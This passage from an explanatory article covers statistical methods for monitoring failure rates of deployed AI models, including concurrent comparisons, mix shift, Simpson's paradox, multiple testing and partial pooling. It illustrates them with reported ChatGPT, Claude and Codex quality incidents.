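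The comparison has weaknesses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI updated ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions) and made other adjustments during each release, so the product changed somewhat even while the model stayed the same. They also left out GPT-5.4 because they had too short a period for it, which leaves only two changes of model.

Sampling error may also explain part of the result. The study's sample of about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations covers nearly 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 conversations a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour as rare as unsafe help with self-harm (5.6 per 100,000) would appear less than once a week on average, and its measured weekly rate would vary widely even if the true rate stayed constant.

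Still, the finding is a serious problem for before-and-after comparisons. Disallowed sexual content rose from 88.7 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 110.2 with GPT-5.4. The difference is about 2.8 standard errors, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. But the GPT-5.2 conversations ran from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 conversations came from two weeks in March. Users may have asked for different things after the holidays. The 24% rise is therefore weak evidence that the model got worse, though the more than fivefold rise in extremism is harder to explain by the difference in dates.

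### Running both versions at once

The developer can keep changes in traffic over time from distorting the comparison by running both versions at once and assigning users to them at random. Suppose the old version fails 1.0% of the time in the first week. In the second week, a news story brings in harder questions. The old version would fail 1.3% of the time on that week's traffic, and the new version fails 1.2% of the time. A before-and-after comparison would show the failure rate rising from 1.0% to 1.2%, while a concurrent comparison would show that the new version is slightly better.

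The developer can hash each user's ID with a secret key and use the result to pick the version. It should assign users rather than single messages, because a conversation that switches models partway through doesn't properly test either version. The analysis then has to group outputs by user, since outputs from the same user resemble each other. Any change to the system prompt or the tools during the test should reach both groups on the same day. Letting people volunteer for the new version would bias the comparison, because the enthusiasts who volunteer use the product differently from other users.

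The groups don't have to be the same size. A cautious developer might give the new version to 5% of users and grade the same number of outputs from each group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,740 graded outputs per version. For rare violations, Dobi and colleagues suggest using a labelled random sample to convert a classifier's risk scores into estimated chances of a violation. The developer can then average those chances over each group's full logs, but errors in the conversion can make the comparison inaccurate.

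If the developer has decided to release the new version to everyone, it can keep a small random group on the old version for a few more weeks. Without such a group, it can't separate the effect of the release from whatever else happened that month.

### Keeping one sample random

Monitoring tends to change how outputs are sampled. After an alarm about medical advice, the developer grades more medical conversations, and after the developer retrains its risk classifier, the classifier flags different outputs. The estimates remain comparable if the developer weights the samples correctly, but a year of such changes creates many chances to get a weight wrong.

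*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives confidence sequences that remain valid even when earlier results influence which outputs people check. Every output must have a known chance of being checked, and that chance can't be too small. The method uses human checks to correct an automatic grade, and the margin of error on that correction is inversely proportional to the lowest chance of being checked, so cutting the minimum from 10% to 1% makes the margin ten times as wide.

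As a simple safeguard, the developer can set aside part of the budget for a random sample whose rules never change. Of 2,000 gradings a day, it might reserve 500. Over a 30-day month, these give a margin of about 0.16 points around a 1% rate, which is too wide for daily alarms but narrow enough to check the adaptive estimate. If the two estimates differ by more than their margins allow, the developer should check the weights for errors before looking for a change in the model. Pinterest also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to tell a change in the content from a change in the grader.

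When an alarm survives these checks, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests responses ranging from recalibration and human review to suspending a single feature. Xie also warns that guarantees calculated before the change may no longer hold. The developer then needs a new baseline, but should collect it only after understanding the cause. Otherwise, the chart will treat the higher failure rate as normal.

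## When a pooled rate hides a change in one group

The overall failure rate can stay flat while one group of users gets a much worse product. Suppose the invented developer's coding agents start to fail twice as often, just as customers run fewer API jobs and chat use grows.

| Stream | Share before | Failure rate before | Share after | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 0.2% | 83% | 0.2% |
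| Coding agents | 15% | 2% | 15% | 4% |
| API jobs | 5% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| All traffic | 100% | 0.96% | 100% | 0.97% |

Coding failures have doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000 per million requests. API failures have fallen from 5,000 to 2,000, but only because there are fewer API jobs. The pooled rate has risen by 0.006 percentage points, so the developer would have to grade over 40 million outputs in each period to detect the rise reliably.

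### Separating mix shift from change within groups

Mix shift is a change in the groups' shares of traffic, as opposed to a change in the failure rate inside a group. If W_h and p_h are the share and failure rate of group h before the change, and W′_h and p′_h are the same quantities afterwards, the change in the pooled rate is

p′ − p = Σ (W′_h − W_h) p_h + Σ W′_h (p′_h − p_h)

The sum that uses the old failure rates is the mix shift, here 0.03 × 0.2% − 0.03 × 10% = −0.294 points. The sum that uses the new shares is the change within groups, here 0.15 × 2% = +0.300 points.

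When one group's share and failure rate both change, how much of the pooled change comes from each depends on which period's figures the developer uses. If coding had also grown from 15% to 20% of traffic, the rise in its failure rate would add 0.30 points at the old share and 0.40 at the new one. Using the average of the old and new figures to calculate both parts gives 0.35 points for the failure rate, and the two parts still add up exactly to the total change.

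The developer can also remove the mix shift by reweighting the new failure rates to the old mix:

0.80 × 0.2% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.26%

This fixed-mix rate rises from 0.96% to 1.26%, which is a much better warning than the pooled rate of 0.97%. However, it is less precise, because a random sample of 10,000 outputs from the new traffic contains only about 200 API jobs, and these are weighted up to 5% of the mix. The margin of error is therefore 0.27 points instead of 0.19. With 10,000 outputs from each period, the fixed-mix rate rises by about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold, while the coding rate alone rises by 3.2 standard errors. A fixed mix is useful for a headline figure, but the developer should look for changes in each group's rate.

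A fixed mix also goes out of date. A product launched last month has no share in last year's mix, so the developer has to report it separately or update the mix from time to time. With each update, the developer should calculate one month's rate using both the old and new mixes so that readers can connect the two series.

Whether a change appears as a mix shift or as a change within a group depends on how finely the developer divides the traffic. Suppose short coding tasks fail 1% of the time and long ones 11%. If long tasks grow from 10% to 30% of coding work, the coding failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, although neither kind of task has become less reliable. Dividing coding by task length would show that the increase comes entirely from the shift toward long tasks.

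Developers can cause mix shifts themselves. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its coding agent had got worse. A growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and starts again from the summary. OpenAI had encouraged these longer sessions by adding the feature, and tests showed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. OpenAI then improved compaction and added a warning about long conversations.

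The mix of conversations can change with the time of year. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic saw coursework fall from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rise from 35% to 42%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. If personal conversations failed 10 percentage points more often than coursework, this shift alone would raise the pooled failure rate by 0.7 points.

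The same method works for comparing two groups of users. Claude's longer-standing users had a success rate about 5 points higher than newer users overall, but only about 3 points higher within the same narrow task, so roughly 2 points of the gap came from differences in what people asked for. The gap rose to about 4 points after also controlling for the model, type of use and country.

### Simpson's paradox

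Mix shift can even make the pooled rate move in the opposite direction from the rate in every group, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose the traffic changes as in the first table, but the failure rate rises from 0.2% to 0.25% for chat, from 2% to 2.5% for coding and from 10% to 12% for API jobs. Every stream is 20% to 25% worse, yet the pooled rate falls from 0.96% to 0.82%.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, found a real case in 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents. Project owners accepted 53.8% of the pull requests that listed a co-author and 79.8% of the rest. On these figures, human help seems to make an agent's work worse.

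| Agent | Share of all pull requests | Share with a co-author | Accepted with a co-author | Accepted without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 14.4% | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

For four of the five agents, owners accepted a higher share of the pull requests that listed a co-author than of those that didn't. The pooled figures show the opposite because Codex, which had a high acceptance rate and rarely listed a co-author, supplied about 94% of the pull requests without one. If both groups are given the same mix of agents, the acceptance rate for pull requests with a co-author goes from 26 points lower to about 8 points higher.

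But that lead is also misleading. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project, Devin's gap shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6, and Copilot's from 41.2 to 36.2. More than half of Copilot's pull requests without a co-author were drafts marked as unfinished, and most contained only one commit (a saved set of changes). Among Copilot's pull requests with several commits, the gap was 4.8 points and not statistically significant. But only 38 of these had no co-author, so the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more.

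This last adjustment may be wrong. A person who edits an agent's code often adds a commit, so comparing only pull requests with several commits may remove part of a real benefit. Monitoring a deployed system raises the same problem. If a new version makes more tool calls and the extra calls cause failures, comparing only tasks with equal numbers of calls will hide the increase in failures. It is safer to define groups by things fixed before the model responds, such as the product, the language or the user's request.

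Type of task is often a good way to group outputs. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), project owners accepted 82.1% of agents' changes to documentation but only 66.1% of new features. The gap between the best and worst task types was 29 points, larger than the gap between agents within most task types. If documentation replaced new features in a tenth of an agent's pull requests, its acceptance rate would rise by 1.6 points even if the agent did not improve. Project owners may accept documentation more often partly because they review it more leniently.

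### Offsetting changes in OpenAI's failure categories

A total can also hide changes when it adds up different kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues give rates per 100,000 turns for nine types of disallowed content in ChatGPT.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.0 | 88.7 | +35.7 |
| Hate | 38.0 | 17.8 | −20.2 |
| Harassment | 70.4 | 56.0 | −14.4 |
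| Non-violent wrongdoing | 23.6 | 13.2 | −10.4 |
| Five other categories together | 47.9 | 49.3 | +1.4 |
| Sum | 232.9 | 225.0 | −7.9 |

The sum of the nine rates fell by 3%, while sexual content rose by a factor of 1.7 and hate fell by a factor of 2.1. With about 200,000 conversations for each model, the change in the sum is well within random variation, but the changes in sexual content and hate are each about four standard errors. The sum does reveal broad changes, such as GPT-5.4's, where six of the nine rates rose and the sum reached 274.2.

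These are categories of failure, not groups of users, and one reply may fall into several, so the sum of their rates may be higher than the share of replies that broke a rule. For GPT-5.2, that share was between 88.7 and 225.0 per 100,000. It would be 88.7 if every other violation was in a reply that also had disallowed sexual content, and 225.0 if no reply broke two rules. The range for GPT-5.1 is 70.4 to 232.9, so the share could have risen or fallen from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

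The rise in sexual content may itself come from a change in the mix of conversations. Williams and colleagues also publish simulated rates, which appear to compare each pair of models on the same set of earlier conversations. On conversations from the GPT-5.1 period, the simulated rate of sexual content was 56.2 for GPT-5.1 and 37.8 for GPT-5.2, a third lower. On conversations from its own period, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 100.3. If that reading is correct, GPT-5.2 produced 2.7 times as much disallowed sexual content on the later conversations as on the earlier ones.

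This suggests that the conversations changed more than the model did, but it doesn't prove that. OpenAI may have changed the simulation between the two runs, and the conversations include the model's own earlier replies. If the model goes along with a sexual story in its third reply, a violation in the fourth becomes more likely, and the replay would count that as a difference in the conversation.

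### Anthropic's incidents

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's replies worse. The faults affected different models and platforms on different dates, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic.
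- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A fault in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips sometimes made Claude Haiku 3.5 overlook the most likely next word. Anthropic believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

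Exposure to the misrouting alone varied widely. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had whole conversations with a degraded model while others noticed nothing. As a result, user reports contradicted each other and did not point to a single cause.

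Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted replies were. Suppose 10% of ordinary replies are poor and 20% of misrouted ones are. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate of poor replies rises only to 10.08%, and the developer would need to grade about 2.2 million replies per period to detect the change. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 11.6%, and the developer would need to grade about 5,900. Comparing misrouted replies directly with the rest requires only about 200 of each, but the developer has to log which type of server handled each request.

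Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. It promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

A similar problem occurred in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect customers who used the API directly.

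| Change | Models and sessions affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, unless the user changed the setting | 4 March to 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 16 to 20 April |

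Each change reached different traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the idle-session bug hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions. The instruction to write shorter replies had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic ran a broader set and removed lines of the instructions to see what each one did.

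The 2026 incident is harder to fix with more sampling, because few developers would think to report failure rates by how long a session had been idle. The lower reasoning setting, by contrast, should have visibly affected the overall rate if the developer was measuring the right thing, because most users kept the default. Anthropic's own tests had found slightly weaker results at the lower setting, which the company accepted in exchange for faster replies.

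OpenAI's Codex investigation also began with public complaints, and the product's main metrics did not immediately show a problem. One cause OpenAI found was a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Customers who rely on published totals can miss problems in the same way. OpenAI's status page reports availability across all subscription tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ, according to a notice shown with *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025).

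### Sample sizes for groups

The formula for comparing two rates also applies within a group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in coding failures from 2% to 4%, the developer needs

n = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

coding outputs from each period. If the sample comes from all traffic, only 15% of it will be coding, so the total has to be 1,140 / 0.15, or about 7,600. For a group with 1% of the traffic, the same change would take about 114,000 outputs, so it is usually cheaper to give small groups their own quotas.

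Measuring each group separately can require grading fewer outputs, even when the mix stays the same. If the streams' shares had not changed, the doubling in coding failures would have raised the pooled rate from 0.96% to 1.26%. Detecting that increase takes about 19,100 outputs per period, two and a half times as many as detecting the doubling in the coding stream alone, because failures in other streams add random variation.

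One sample can provide estimates for many groups, as it does at Pinterest. If the logs give a group's total views, Dobi and colleagues only need to estimate how many of those views went to violations. For a group defined later, they may have to estimate the total views too. But the width of each group's interval depends on how many sampled items the group contains.

Published breakdowns by group often rest on very few cases. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports failures in 45 of 194 real conversations with language models. One type of failure accounted for 5 of the 8 failures in coding conversations and 6 of the 12 in academic research conversations. The 95% Wilson intervals for those shares are 31% to 86% and 25% to 75%, which are too wide to tell whether the share differs between the two groups.

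Sampling an equal number of outputs from each group avoids this problem. *BabelArena* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, classified 400 failed runs in each of four languages. Errors in tool use and errors in the order of steps each made up a larger share of failures in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese. These shares describe how agents fail on the benchmark in each language, but not how often they fail in deployment.

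Some apparent differences between groups come from the grader. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), language models used as graders failed to return a usable verdict slightly more often for non-English prompts. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) reports that cues that signal user dissatisfaction in English worked less well in other languages.

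### Testing many groups

If a developer tests each of 50 groups for a change at the usual 5% significance level and nothing has changed, an average of 2.5 groups will appear to have changed.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each of the 50 groups gets 0.1%. The critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.29 standard errors, and the required sample grows by a factor of

(3.29 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.2

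With the correction for 50 groups, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 2,470 outputs per group in each period instead of 1,140, or about 124,000 gradings per period in total. With only three groups, the correction raises the sample size per group by about a third, which is a good reason to decide in advance which groups matter most.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the average share of flagged groups that are false alarms, say to 10%. The developer sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is below k × 0.10 / 50, and flags the first k groups. The limits for the first four p-values are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008. If those p-values are 0.0005, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.03, the method flags three groups, provided no later p-value is below its limit. Bonferroni would flag only the group at 0.0005. The looser rule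 makes sense when a flag only means that someone will read more transcripts.

Another option is to test all 50 groups at 5%, then grade a fresh sample from both periods for each flagged group and test again at 1%. The average number of false alarms falls to 50 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.025. But both tests now have to detect a real change, so if each has 80% power, the chance of catching it is only 64%.

The fresh sample also gives a less biased estimate of the problem's size. Suppose 50 groups all have a true failure rate of 2%, and the developer grades 300 outputs from each. The average group will have six failures, but the worst one will typically have about 12. Its measured rate of 4% is twice the true rate only because the developer picked the highest of 50 noisy figures.

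### Partial pooling

Partial pooling reduces this noise by combining each group's own failure rate with the average over all groups. Let p̂_g be the rate in group g and p̄ the average. The combined estimate is

p̃_g = B_g p̂_g + (1 − B_g) p̄, where B_g = τ² / (τ² + σ_g²)

Here σ_g² is the sampling variance of the group's measured rate, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups. A large group has a small sampling variance, so its estimate depends mostly on its own data, while a small group's estimate moves towards the average.

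The developer can estimate τ² from the spread of the measured rates. Suppose the average failure rate is 2% and the developer grades 100 outputs in each group. Sampling error alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 1.72 points instead, then τ² = 1.72² − 1.4² ≈ 1.0, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 1 point. The table shows the estimate for a group with a measured rate of 6%.

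| Outputs graded in the group | Weight on the group's own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 72% | 4.9% |
| 2,000 | 91% | 5.6% |

If the true rates vary as the formula assumes, partial pooling with 100 outputs per group cuts the average squared error by about two-thirds. This is a large gain for a table of 50 languages, where some of the smallest languages would otherwise rank at the top and bottom by luck.

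Partial pooling makes the estimate worse for a group that really is unusual. If one language truly fails 6% of the time, its partially pooled estimate from 100 outputs will average about 3.4%. An alarm set at 4% will probably not go off, so the developer will probably miss a language that safety monitoring is meant to find. The typical error for that language is about 2.8 percentage points with partial pooling and 2.4 without it.

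The developer can reduce this problem by pooling similar groups. If the model often fails in a language because it has seen little text in it, the estimate for that language should move towards the average for other languages with little training text, not towards a figure dominated by English. The developer can also cap how far any estimate moves from the group's own rate. Most importantly, it should use the unadjusted counts to decide whether to raise an alarm, and keep partial pooling for reporting and ranking.

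### Searching for groups nobody has named

All these methods require a list of groups, but nobody would have listed Anthropic's idle sessions. To find such groups, the developer can search the graded outputs for combinations of recorded features with unusually high failure rates.

A simple first step is to compare a feature's share of failures with its share of traffic. If sessions that resume after an hour make up 3% of traffic but 12% of failures, they fail four times as often as average. A decision tree automates the search for such features by repeatedly splitting the outputs on whichever feature best separates failures from successes. It can find a combination, such as long sessions on old hardware, that checking each feature separately would miss.

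The Codex team trained models to predict hourly user retention from software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware, subscription plan and other features. The results gave some support to earlier tests showing slightly worse performance on older hardware, and OpenAI stopped using that hardware. Retention is a weak measure of quality because people stop using a product for many reasons, but it is available for every user without grading.

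Complaints can also suggest which groups to measure separately. Codex's new feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. A developer can have a language model read complaints or failed transcripts and describe what they have in common. The developer then needs a rule for finding every output that fits the description, including the successful ones, because calculating a failure rate requires counting both successes and failures.

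These searches test far more groups than the developer may realise. Ten yes-or-no features define 20 single groups and 180 pairs. Testing all 200 at the 5% level would give about ten false alarms if nothing was wrong. The developer can guard against this by searching one half of the graded sample and testing the few best candidates on the other half. If users can appear more than once, all of a user's outputs should go into the same half. Otherwise, a run of bad outputs from one user could appear in both halves and look like a confirmed pattern.

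Analysts can find a change in one group only if the logs record which outputs belong to it. Recording the server, software version, model settings, tools and idle time takes little work compared with grading. Problems in very small groups are still hard to detect, because a random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain at most about 25 affected by a bug like the one in Codex. If the fault leaves an obvious trace, automatically checking every output works better than sampling. After its 2025 incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

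### When one pooled rate is enough

Pooling is appropriate when the question is about the total. If the hypothetical developer wants to know how many failed requests its support staff will have to handle, 9,660 per million is the right figure, regardless of which streams the failures come from. The failures should also be similar enough to add together, because a count that treats a badly formatted table and a leaked password as one failure each is of little use.

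Pooling also works when two versions run at the same time and users are randomly assigned to them. The difference between the pooled rates is then a fair estimate of the average effect, though it can still hide harm to one group if another group improves.

The developer can report a single rate for two groups if their rates differ too little to affect any decision, but a test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the difference is that small. Suppose the developer grades 1,000 replies in each of two languages and finds 20 failures in one and 26 in the other. The difference is 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 1.9. The failure rates could be the same, or one could be nearly twice the other, so the developer should keep reporting the languages separately until it has graded more replies.
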